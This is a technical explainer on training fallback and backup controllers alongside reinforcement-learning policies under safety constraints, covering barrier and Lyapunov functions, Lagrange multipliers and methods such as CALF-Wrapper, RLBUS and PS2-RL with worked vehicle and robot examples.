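# Training a fallback controller alongside a reinforcement-learning policy under safety constraints

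## What a fallback controller does and the concepts behind it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Errors such as crashes are acceptable in a simulator but not in a real robot or vehicle, and even a fully trained controller can meet a situation its training never covered. One remedy is to add a second controller. The learned controller, or primary policy, pursues the task and is in charge by default. The fallback controller replaces the primary policy's action when that action would break a safety constraint, or when the primary policy is stuck and cannot make progress safely.

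A fallback controller can be a rule as crude as "brake hard", an optimisation problem solved at every step, or a second learned policy trained at the same time as the primary one. Training two policies together is more complicated because the fallback affects which states the primary policy visits, and the primary policy affects which emergencies appear in the fallback's training data.

### States, actions and values

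The *state* describes the system at one moment; for a car, say, its position and speed. The *action* is what the controller does next, such as applying the brakes, and the *reward* is the number that comes back. Add the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the result is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field. A *policy* π maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return,

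$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A *value function* V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Anyone who knew Q exactly for the best policy could pick the best action in every state, so much of reinforcement learning is about estimating Q. *Actor-critic* methods do this with two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q, and training moves its estimate for the current step towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step (the Bellman update). The actor is the policy,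 and training shifts it towards actions with a high estimated Q. Soft actor-critic, a version that also rewards some randomness in the policy, is a common base for safety methods.

A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, action, reward, next state and, in safety work, often a cost. The algorithm trains on random batches from the buffer, so its data can be old and can come from a different controller. This is convenient, but when a fallback controller intervenes, some of the stored actions are not ones the primary policy chose.

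### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The oldest way to put safety into this model is the constrained Markov decision process. It attaches a cost $c_t$ to each transition and caps the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^{t}\,c_t\Big]\le d .$$

This is a cumulative constraint, and it can permit a crash. Suppose a crash ends the trip and has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discount. A limit of d = 0.1 then allows a policy that crashes on one trip in ten. Discounting weakens the constraint on later crashes. At $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 contributes $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, so a policy that crashes at step 300 on every trip satisfies a limit of 0.05. Setting d to zero rules out crashes in principle, but an algorithm that estimates the average cost from samples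 can hardly establish that it is exactly zero.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) argues that a constraint on the expectation over trajectories can still allow particular states to be unsafe. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, likewise treat a limit on expected cost as weaker than a condition that must hold at every time step. They distinguish both from a chance constraint, which requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

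A state-wise constraint drops the sum and requires $c_t \le w$ at every transition. Many physical constraints have this form. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface, however well it handled earlier glasses. "State-wise" can also describe a limit on expected cost. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) bounds the expected cost at each state, which is far tighter than a bound on the trajectory total but does not guarantee that every transition stays within the limit.

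Methods also differ in when the constraint holds. The survey by Zhao and colleagues separates methods whose final policy is safe from those whose intermediate policies are all safe too. Much of the interest in fallback controllers comes from the second goal, because a partly trained policy usually can't be trusted to control a machine by itself.

### The safe set and irrecoverable states

Even a state-wise constraint applies only to the system's current state, so it can be satisfied when a future violation is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that decelerate it at 5 m/s² needs $v^2/2a$ = 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If an obstacle stands 35 m ahead and the car cannot steer around it, the car has not yet violated the constraint, but it will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even under full braking.

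Such a state is *irrecoverable*, which Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) define in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* as a state that is not itself a violation but from which every sequence of actions leads to one. The *safe set* contains the states from which some controller can avoid violations indefinitely. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car at 80 km/h, whose state is irrecoverable 1 m from the curb and safe 1 km away. Intermediate distances are harder to classify, and the boundary depends on the dynamics. On a wet road where the first car's brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², its stopping distance doubles to 80 m, so a state 60 m from the obstacle changes from safe to irrecoverable at the same speed.

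The car takes four seconds to brake from 20 m/s, so a planner that predicts four seconds of motion can find any unavoidable collision. Thomas and colleagues assume in their method that some such horizon exists. In general the horizon can be very long, and *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that safe control may then need perfect knowledge of the dynamics over arbitrarily long periods. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, computes the safe set directly from a model by working backwards from the failure states. Its classical form uses a grid over the state space, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit for that approach at six dimensions. A walking robot has many more, which is why people learn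 approximations.

The word "safe" can mislead readers of the papers. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) follows viability theory and calls every state outside the failure set safe, including those that lead inevitably to failure. The paper focuses on a smaller set, the viability kernel, from which some policy avoids failure for a finite number of steps with high probability. The number of steps is finite because the model includes unbounded random disturbances, which no controller can be guaranteed to withstand forever.

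### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A *control barrier function* makes membership of a safe region something that a controller can check one step at a time. It is a function h of the state, non-negative where the system is safe. In the discrete-time form that Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, use at Oxford, every state with h ≥ 0 must offer at least one action for which

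$$h(x_{t+1})-h(x_t)\ \ge\ -\eta\,h(x_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le 1 .$$

Rearranged, this reads $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$. The function may shrink by at most a fraction η per step, so it never turns negative. (Some authors, Kushwaha and Biron among them, define the safe region by h ≤ 0, which reverses the signs.)

For the car, a natural choice for $h$ is the spare distance, which is the distance $d$ to the obstacle minus the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/10$. The table shows the inequality at 20 m/s with η = 0.1 and time steps of 0.1 s.

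| Distance to obstacle | h now | Lowest h permitted after one step | h after coasting | h after full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| 50 m | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 35 m | −5 | already outside the set | −7 | −5 |

At 60 m the car may coast. At 50 m coasting would use up two metres of spare distance, but the inequality permits only one, so the car has to brake at roughly 2.5 m/s². At 40 m only full braking is permitted. Full braking always leaves h unchanged, so a permitted action exists wherever h ≥ 0, which makes h a valid barrier function.

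Using distance alone, h = d, fails that test. At 35 m, the condition allows the distance to shrink by 3.5 m in one step. Coasting shrinks it by only 2 m, so the inequality holds even though a collision is already certain. If the car coasts on to 10 m, the condition allows a loss of only 1 m, but the car loses almost 2 m even under full braking. Distance alone is enough only for systems that can stop at once. One of the Oxford simulations uses such a system, a unicycle with no momentum because the control signal sets its velocity directly. The barrier there is the squared distance to each obstacle minus a margin. Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested only barrier functions that the control signal affects within a single step. They also assume that someone has written down a valid h before training starts.

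A valid barrier function can be too conservative. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* states that its region always lies inside the true safe set, but the region may be much smaller. If an engineer assumes the brakes can decelerate the car at only 4 m/s², the calculated stopping distance is 50 m. The controller will then treat a car at 45 m as unable to stop in time, even though it could stop with 5 m to spare.

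Where a barrier function keeps the system away from danger, a *Lyapunov function* L draws it to a goal. It is zero at the goal state, positive everywhere else, and must shrink as the system moves:

$$L(x_{t+1})-L(x_t)\ \le\ -\beta\,L(x_t),\qquad \beta>0 .$$

With β = 0.1, this measure of distance falls by at least a tenth per step. Classical control engineers construct L by hand, but the Oxford group learns it as a value function whose "reward" is the distance between the next state and the goal. The group requires the decrease to hold on average.

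The two inequalities can contradict each other. If the car is at rest against the bumper of a parked lorry and its destination is 100 m beyond, moving closer to the destination breaks the barrier condition, and staying put breaks the Lyapunov condition. A state in which the car cannot satisfy both conditions is called an *infeasible state*. It differs from an irrecoverable state because the car is in no danger. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues at Oxford, the unicycle gets trapped near obstacles in this way, and their second controller serves partly to free it.

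### What a Lagrange multiplier means

Neural networks learn by following the gradient of a single objective, so an algorithm has to fold the constraints into that objective somehow. The usual device is the Lagrangian. For a limit d on an expected cost $J_C$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Training looks for the policy that maximises this expression and the multiplier λ that minimises it. The multiplier sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. Suppose a fast policy earns a return of 100 at a cost of 5, a slow one earns 80 at a cost of 1, and the limit is 1. At λ = 2 the fast policy scores 100 − 2 × 4 = 92, more than the slow one's 80. At λ = 10 it scores only 60. The two tie at λ = 5, and above that the slow policy, which respects the limit, scores higher. The right λ isn't known in advance, so algorithms raise it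 while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the cost is below. If the optimal policy's cost is below the limit, the multiplier is zero.

A single λ for a cumulative constraint has the same weakness as the constraint, because it penalizes the average. The Oxford method instead penalizes one-step violations of the barrier inequality. For each state in a batch from the replay buffer, it records how much the next state would violate the inequality, or zero if it would not, and then averages these values. Because no value is negative, a comfortable margin in one state cannot offset a violation in another, and the average is zero only if no state in the batch violates the inequality. Training seldom brings the average to exactly zero, and the batch covers only states that the system has visited. The method also adds the square of each averaged violation as a further penalty, which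 makes the objective an *augmented Lagrangian*.

### Fallback controllers and backup policies

Papers use "fallback", "backup", "recovery" and "shield" almost interchangeably, which hides a difference in what the second controller guarantees. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of these terms. A fallback policy is "merely a candidate", a control law that might keep the system safe and whose predicted trajectory can be checked over a finite horizon. A backup policy carries a recovery guarantee. It requires a known terminal set, inside the region where the constraints hold, that the system never leaves while the backup policy is running. From any state in a surrounding set of recoverable states, the backup policy must bring the system into that terminal set within a fixed time T, without violating the constraints on the way.

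Full braking gives the car such a guarantee. The terminal set contains the states in which the car is at rest short of the obstacle, and a car with its brakes on stays there. With a top speed of 20 m/s, braking brings the car into this set within four seconds from any state with zero or more spare distance. The guarantee fails on the wet road, or if the obstacle is an oncoming lorry.

Kim and colleagues simulated a situation of this kind. A delivery robot with a top speed of 2.85 m/s meets hospital stretchers that fill the corridor and move at 3 m/s. Stopping leaves the robot in their path, and retreating only delays the encounter. Over 100 test cases, the four methods with a single prescribed backup or fallback reached the goal between 0% and 14% of the time. The group's own method, which compares many candidate manoeuvres at each step, including turning into a side room, reached it in 86%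 of cases. Two other methods with access to several manoeuvres managed only 0% and 1%, so the rule for choosing among manoeuvres also mattered. The group's method still failed in 12% of cases, either through a collision or because the controller had no permitted action. Such failures are to be expected when the candidate manoeuvres are predicted only seven seconds ahead and have no terminal set.

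By this standard, the "backup controller" of Zhao and colleagues at Oxford is a fallback controller. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem with the barrier inequalities as constraints. Each inequality has a slack variable, a term that lets the solver exceed the limit for a penalty, so that a solution always exists. The slack is a sensible engineering choice, but it rules out a safety guarantee. Nearly every fallback that is itself a trained network also lacks a guarantee, unless someone has verified the set of states from which it recovers.

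### Why separate the task from safety, and what it costs

A single policy can in principle do both jobs. Thomas and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system a large enough penalty C for every step spent in a violation makes every optimal policy safe:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max},$$

where H is the longest time, in steps, between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation itself. For the car, with H = 40 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.5 per step is already enough. The result covers the optimum, however, and training passes through many worse policies before it gets near. A learner without a model of the dynamics typically has to experience violations in order to learn that they are bad.

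A separate fallback can act from the start of training. Separating reward from safety may also improve performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) argues that it keeps the primary policy from performing badly through excessive caution, because that policy no longer has to weigh safety in its own updates. In *SEVI* (2026), a method for training on real robots, the recovery policy only replaces actions at execution time and leaves the primary policy's objective unchanged. Engineers can also test a fallback such as a braking manoeuvre without knowing the reward function. However, the separation is often incomplete. The dead-ends paper points out that earlier methods judged whether an action was unsafe partly by what the primary policy would do next, so a poor primary policy made harmless actions look dangerous.

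Many researchers have assumed that the price of the second controller is a lower return. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound on the return that an existing policy loses when a filter alters its actions:

$$\text{loss of return}\ \le\ \gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\bar\delta}\,\big/\,(1-\gamma)^2 .$$

Here ε is the largest advantage (the difference between Q and V), and $\bar\delta$ caps how far the filter shifts the distribution of actions in any state, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The bound is correct but loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and $\bar\delta$ = 0.0001, it allows a loss of 140, even though the total reward is at most 100 when each reward is between 0 and 1. If the filter substitutes an action that the primary policy would never have taken, the divergence is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss.

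Earlier work had found that a primary policy unaware of the filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering still need not lower the best achievable return, provided the policy trains with the filter in place and keeps it at deployment. This seems right for a filter that blocks only actions leading out of the safe set, since the best safe policy never takes those actions. A filter that brakes at 50 m when 40 m would be enough can still lower the return, because the best safe policy may use those ten metres.

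The fallback also causes a more persistent problem in training. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that, for the primary policy, the recovery policy and the switching rule are part of the environment and change its dynamics. For example, when the primary policy tells the car to accelerate near the obstacle, the fallback takes over and the car slows down. It is then unclear whether the Bellman update should use the action the primary policy proposed or the one the fallback carried out. The pseudocode of Zhao and colleagues at Oxford leaves steps taken under the fallback out of the replay buffer. *Recovery RL* (2020) keeps these steps and relabels each with the proposed action, as if the primary policy had executed it, so the critic learns what happens when the primary policy proposes that action. *RECREG* (2026), which trains both policies simultaneously,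 changes the Bellman update to account for safety.

Relabelling works well while the fallback stays fixed. If the fallback is also learning, the same proposal in the same state can lead to a different outcome later in training, so old transitions in the buffer become out of date. Eisele and colleagues avoid this by training the two networks in turn. In each round, they train the safety filter inside a learned model until it passes a test, then train the control policy with that filter held fixed. They reset both networks before the next round. On two simulated tasks, they report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established methods, but both networks must be trained from scratch in every round.

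## Choosing between a fixed, a computed and a learned fallback

The simplest way to keep the fallback from changing during training is to freeze a controller that already works, even if it is slow or wasteful, and train only the primary policy. An engineer without such a controller can have a solver compute the fallback's action at every step, or train a network to choose it. These methods rely less on an existing controller, but most of them need a good model of the system.

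### Fixed controllers

In an early example from computer networking, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues set out to train a load balancer while it was in use (*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, 2019). A load balancer decides which server handles each request. When a server is slow to respond, the load balancer can send a duplicate request to another one, which shortens the wait in light traffic but overwhelms the servers in heavy traffic. The best policy therefore depends on the workload, and a policy that has to relearn after a sudden change in workload makes mistakes that can build up a backlog it never clears.

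The group's remedy, which it called training wheels, starts with a safety condition on the longest queue at any server. When that queue exceeds 100 requests, a fixed rule takes over and sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. The rule need not be good at minimising response times. It only has to drain the queues from whatever state it inherits, which it eventually does as long as the total load is within the servers' capacity. Training then minimises

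$$\sum_i (t_i-t_{i-1})\,M_i\;+\;\beta\sum_i (t_i-t_{i-1})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{fallback active at step } i],$$

where $t_i$ is the time of step $i$ and $M_i$ the number of unfinished requests. The first sum is the total time that requests spend waiting, and the second charges the primary policy for time spent under the fallback. Without this charge, the policy would learn to trigger the fallback on purpose, because early in training the shortest-queue rule earns more reward than the policy's own random choices. The same trap awaits anyone who attaches a competent fallback to an untrained policy and lets the policy collect the reward.

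Mao and colleagues prove that the restriction does not lower the best achievable performance if the best policy never enters the states in which the fallback would act. Their proof covers an idealised version in which the system can never leave those states and the penalty for entering them is infinite, whereas the real scheme has a finite β and a fallback that leads the system back out. The condition may also fail, since a threshold of 100 requests excludes the best policy if that policy would sometimes let a queue grow to 120.

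The group tested the scheme on ten simulated servers of unequal speed. While training continued, they changed the mix of request sizes, then doubled the request rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds. After each change, the old policy drove the longest queue past 100, the fallback drained it, and the policy gradually adapted. When the fallback activated repeatedly after a long quiet period, the algorithm made the policy's choices more random so that it explored again. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds, whereas the system collapsed under an agent without the fallback.

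The queue thus grew well past its threshold, which is acceptable when the threshold is an early warning and a few hundred waiting requests do little harm. A car cannot safely overshoot its stopping point in the same way, and the group lists self-driving vehicles as a case with no fallback that is guaranteed safe. Training wheels suit systems in which the effects of a bad action fade, as when servers clear a backlog. They also waste data, because the group's training method learns only from the policy's own actions and has to discard everything recorded under the fallback.

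A fixed fallback can also serve a purpose unrelated to constraint violations. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines two controllers. The fallback is known to reach a set of goal states and stay there, but with a poor return. The primary policy, already trained with a standard algorithm, collects more reward but might never reach the goal. The method, CALF-Wrapper ("critic as Lyapunov function"), chooses between the two at each step and changes neither.

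The choice depends on the primary policy's critic, $\hat v$, which estimates the return from the current state. The wrapper stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state. The primary policy acts if

$$\hat v(s_t)\ \ge\ v^\dagger_t+\nu ,$$

where ν is a fixed positive margin, and the new estimate then becomes the reference value. If the estimate has not risen enough, the primary policy still acts with a probability $\rho_t$, which allows for errors in the critic. These probabilities must shrink fast enough for their sum over all time to be finite. The implementation uses $\rho_t=p\lambda^t$ with λ below 1. In all other cases the fallback acts, and by default it always acts inside the goal set.

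The guarantee follows from counting how often the primary policy can act. If the critic's estimate starts at −200, cannot exceed 0, and must rise by ν = 10 each time the test succeeds, the test can succeed at most 20 times. With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, the random draws add at most 100 steps on average. So with probability one, the primary policy eventually stops acting for good, and the fallback then takes the system to the goal. Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, the combination does too. The only other requirement is an upper bound on the critic, which they impose by clipping its output.

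The requirement that the fallback work from every state is demanding. A controller that can only balance a pendulum near the top does not meet it, because the primary policy may leave the pendulum hanging. The theorem also gives no bound on the time needed to reach the goal. A second theorem bounds the probability of reaching it by a given time, but requires a known rate at which the fallback reduces the expected distance to the goal, a continuous critic, and a bounded region of high critic values. With p and λ both close to 1, the wrapper behaves almost exactly like the primary policy over an episode of ordinary length, so the guarantee can still hold but lose most of its practical effect.

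CALF-Wrapper neither detects nor prevents constraint violations, as its paper states. Its theory assumes a fallback that can reach the goal from every state, which rules out unrecoverable events such as a crash. The four simulated tasks are consistent with that assumption: a pendulum, a pole that must swing up on a cart, a robot that can collect a moving treasure before reaching its goal, and an underwater vehicle that should stay out of a contaminated zone. Entering that zone lowers the vehicle's reward but is not forbidden. The paper reports that the wrapper can attain the highest possible observed rate of reaching the goal while still performing the task well. The wrapper also needs little computation and no model of the system, since each decision takes one evaluation of the critic, a random number and a few comparisons.

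### A fallback computed at each step

An engineer with a model but no finished controller can let a solver find the fallback's action. Zhao and colleagues at Oxford do this in their Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic of 2023, for the infeasible states in which the barrier and Lyapunov conditions conflict. Written in terms of the action u that the system carries out, their problem is

$$\min_{u,\,\epsilon}\ \tfrac12\,(u-u_{\text{nom}})^{\top}Q\,(u-u_{\text{nom}})+\sum_i k_i\,\epsilon_i^2+\kappa\,\nabla L(x_t)\cdot g(x_t)\,u$$

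$$\text{subject to}\quad h_i(x_{t+1})-h_i(x_t)\ \ge\ -\eta\,h_i(x_t)-\epsilon_i\quad\text{for every constraint } i .$$

The first term keeps the action close to a nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the engineer chooses for the task. For a unicycle trapped beside an obstacle, the group used the largest permitted control signal to push it free. For a car too close to the one behind it, they used zero. The last term favours actions that reduce the learned Lyapunov function L, so the fallback tends to move towards the goal when the barrier conditions allow it. Unlike this preference, each barrier condition is a constraint, though its slack variable $\epsilon_i$ softens it.

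To predict $x_{t+1}$, the solver needs a control-affine model:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t)+g(x_t)\,u_t+d(x_t).$$

The action appears in such a model only where it is multiplied by g, so doubling the action doubles its effect on the next state. The engineer supplies f and g. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to data and estimates its own uncertainty, learns the remainder d. The group stops updating the Gaussian process after a certain number of episodes because it scales poorly to large datasets. If each barrier function is also linear in the action (up to a constant), the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. A barrier built from the squared distance to an obstacle is quadratic in the action, so the group suggests using a local linear approximation or a more general solver.

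The slack variables loosen the constraint even in states where a fully compliant action exists. In an example with Q = 1, k = 10 and no goal term, a single constraint requires a correction of 1 unit to the nominal action, and each unit of correction raises the next barrier value by one. The optimal solution corrects by 20/21, or about 0.95, and falls short of the barrier condition by about 0.05. Adding a goal term that pulls the other way with a strength of 1 doubles the shortfall. Raising k reduces the shortfall but never removes it.

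Actuator limits are also a difficulty because the published program does not bound the action. The barrier function therefore has to account for what the machine can do. The spare distance does this for the car, unlike distance alone. For a complicated machine, finding such a function may be harder than writing a fallback controller. In the group's simulations, the whole system had fewer safety violations than methods without barriers, but the group did not test it without the fallback to measure the fallback's contribution.

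### Training a backup to enlarge a guaranteed safe set

Control engineers can avoid designing a large barrier function by hand if they have a backup policy and have certified its terminal set, however small. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of states that satisfy the constraints now and $\mathcal B$ the terminal set, or certified region, inside it. From a state x, a program simulates the backup policy for T seconds and computes

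$$h_T(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T}h_{\mathcal S}\big(\phi(x,\tau)\big),\ \ h_{\mathcal B}\big(\phi(x,T)\big)\Big\},$$

where φ(x, τ) is the predicted state after τ seconds and each h is non-negative inside its set. The result is non-negative when the predicted trajectory stays within the constraints and ends in the certified region. The states that pass this test form a set that the system need never leave, since the backup policy is always available. This construction is a *backup control barrier function*.

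The construction allows a neural network to serve as the backup policy without any advance proof about the network. Suppose a half-trained backup brakes the car at 2.5 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 80 m to stop, so at that speed the test rejects every state closer to the obstacle than 80 m. A fully trained backup brakes at 5 m/s² and needs only 40 m, so the test can accept states from 40 m outwards. Poor training thus makes the system more cautious without making it less safe. The prediction must also be long enough for the car to stop. If it covers only T = 3 seconds, even the fully trained backup leaves the car moving at 5 m/s when the prediction ends, so the test rejects a starting speed of 20 m/s at any distance, although the car could stop a second later.

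*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) combines several hand-designed backup policies, each with its own certified region, with a neural one in an algorithm called RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield). The neural backup copies the hand-designed policy inside that policy's certified region, shifts smoothly to the network's output across a narrow band around the region, and uses only the network's output elsewhere. At every step, the algorithm simulates all the backups and evaluates how well each would keep the system safe. Well inside the combined safe set, a quadratic program then picks the permitted action closest to the primary policy's proposed action. Near the boundary, control shifts smoothly to a weighted mix of the backup policies.

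The filter has to run these simulations anyway, and the neural backup learns from them, including those of the hand-designed policies. Every state and action along a predicted trajectory receives the same reward, the safety value h of the state where the prediction began. The filter must also compute how each predicted trajectory would change if the current state were slightly different. Earlier work solved $n+n^2$ differential equations for this, where n is the number of state variables. Rabiee and Safari solve 2n, or 20 instead of 110 for a system with ten variables.

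They prove that a system that starts inside the combined safe set stays there forever, however bad the neural backup is. The result requires exact knowledge of deterministic, control-affine dynamics and a safety margin to cover the gaps between sampled times. It also holds only while the network weights are fixed. A state may be safe only because the current network can recover from it, and an update made while the system is in that state could remove that ability. The published algorithm avoids this by changing the backup's weights only between episodes. Anyone who updates the backup mid-trajectory would have to check that the new version can still recover from the current state.

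RLBUS can train the primary policy and the backup at the same time. The primary policy steers the system towards high-reward states, so the backup trains mostly near those states, and the safe set grows where the primary policy needs it. Rabiee and Safari demonstrated this on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. The most rewarding angle, 0.8 radians from upright, lay outside the safe set that the two hand-designed backups provided. After 100 episodes, the enlarged set included it. An unconstrained learner committed several violations in training. The filter prevented all violations with or without the neural backup, but the version with the neural backup achieved a higher return. The result is clear, but the system had only two state variables and the program had an exact model of its dynamics.

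*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) applies the same construction to a ten-dimensional system and trains the two policies one after the other. The method, PS2-RL, starts with a certified region around an equilibrium, and a simple linear controller keeps the system inside it. A network then learns to reach that region from outside. A run that arrives safely after N steps has value $\beta^N$, with β just below 1. At β = 0.99, the value is 0.82 for arrival after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100. Crashing and wandering forever both have value zero. Treating them alike makes sense for a backup policy, because a state that leads to either one doesn't belong in the set from which the backup recovers, though it would be strange in a policy meant for general use.

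Yun and colleagues then freeze the backup and train the primary policy with a projection layer on its output. The layer predicts the backup's trajectory from the current state and moves the proposed action to the nearest one that keeps a safe recovery available. Because the backup is fixed, the constraints are linear in the action, and the backup's action always satisfies them, so the layer needs no slack variables, unlike the Oxford program. The layer is also differentiable, so the learning algorithm can account for how it will change each proposed action.

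The method was safe in all test episodes of two simulated tasks, each with ten training runs and 1,000 episodes per run. In both tasks, the group chose a reference path that leaves the safe set. The unicycle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre line while following a path that swings 2.5 m to either side. The quadrotor had to stay below a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 m. The table compares the learned backup with a hand-designed one inside the same method, and with a single policy trained with soft actor-critic and a Lagrange multiplier. Errors are root-mean-square distances from the reference path.

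| Method | Unicycle: lateral error | Unicycle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Single policy with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Single policy with a high penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |

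Both versions of PS2-RL were equally safe, so the benefit of learning the backup was better performance. On the quadrotor, the share of task-relevant states from which the backup could recover rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling it rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. This larger set of recoverable states lets the primary policy fly closer to the limit. In the last row, a plain policy with a heavy penalty was almost always safe without any fallback, but its error was roughly twice as large. An engineer who can tolerate that error and doesn't need a guarantee may find a fallback hard to justify.

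A further test on the quadrotor shows that the primary policy comes to rely on the projection layer. No episode was safe when the group removed the layer after training. A policy trained without the layer was safe in every episode once they added it, but its tracking was 41–45% worse.

The computation is modest. On a single graphics processor, the quadrotor's backup took 40 minutes to train, its primary policy took 12.75 hours, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling nearly tripled the number of inequalities, from 110 to 312, but raised decision time by only about a third. The computation needed for prediction grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than that of a grid method, which grows exponentially.

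The guarantee again assumes a known, deterministic model, and the system must start in a state from which the frozen backup can recover. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware or with uncertain dynamics. They show that the final policy is the best among those this backup can certify, though it may fall short of the best safe policy overall. In a separate study of the unicycle with a longer prediction time, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest possible set on the cross-section they examined. The same comparison is not easy for the quadrotor, because it requires computing the largest set in ten dimensions, which the method was designed to avoid.

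No experiment compares PS2-RL with RLBUS directly. Training the backup first and then freezing it gives the primary policy a stable environment, but the engineer must decide beforehand which states to train the backup on. Training the two together selects those states automatically, but the safe set then shifts as the primary policy learns. Avoiding violations during training also matters less because an exact model is required, and an engineer who has one can let the policy crash harmlessly in simulation. For most projects with a good simulator, training the backup first seems more practical.

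### Using the fallback as the starting point

A frozen controller can also serve as the foundation of the primary policy. Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, borrow the idea from low-rank adaptation, a way of fine-tuning large language models in which engineers freeze the original network and add small trainable modules. Here the frozen part is a certified backup controller, and the policy is

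$$\pi_\theta(x)=\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)+\varphi_\theta(x),$$

where φ is a neural network whose last layer starts with all its weights at zero. Before training, the policy is therefore identical to the backup. The network gradually adds corrections, except in a small region around the goal, where the backup always acts alone.

Every update to the weights must then preserve safety. Cao and Borrelli use the backup's own expected cost as a yardstick. Let $V_{\text{safe}}(x)$ be the total future cost if the backup runs from state x, and $Q_{\text{safe}}(x,u)$ the total if the system takes action u once and then hands over to the backup. The new policy has to satisfy

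$$Q_{\text{safe}}\big(x,\pi_\theta(x)\big)\ \le\ V_{\text{safe}}(x)+\tilde\alpha(\lVert x\rVert),$$

where the allowance $\tilde\alpha$ is smaller than the least cost of a single step. Suppose the backup's future cost is 100, one step costs at least 5, and the allowance is 4. The new policy's action may then lead to a total of at most 104. After the system has paid at least 5 for the step, at most 99 remains. The backup's future cost falls at every step, so it acts as a Lyapunov function, and the system approaches the goal without ever having to switch to the backup.

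The condition applies to actions, but training changes weights, and no formula connects the two. The algorithm therefore simulates a number of recent candidate updates and records how close each comes to breaking the condition. It uses these results, and a bound on how sharply safety can change as the weights move, to determine which combinations of those updates are permitted. It then picks the permitted combination nearest to the ordinary gradient step. Leaving the weights unchanged is always permitted, so the algorithm never has to make an unsafe update to a safe policy. Progress is slow because this projection cannot find a direction that the recent candidates don't contain.

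The proof covers linear, deterministic systems and requires the condition to hold at every state from which the backup can recover. In practice, Cao and Borrelli check it on a grid. Their control task is to move an object along a line with limited force. It has two state variables, and a 50 × 50 grid places the test points about 0.6 units apart. The same resolution in ten dimensions would need roughly $10^{17}$ points. The algorithm also uses past updates to estimate a bound on how sharply safety can change. It starts with a value that is likely to be too low and raises it after a failed check. The guarantee therefore depends on the grid being fine enough and the estimated bound being high enough.

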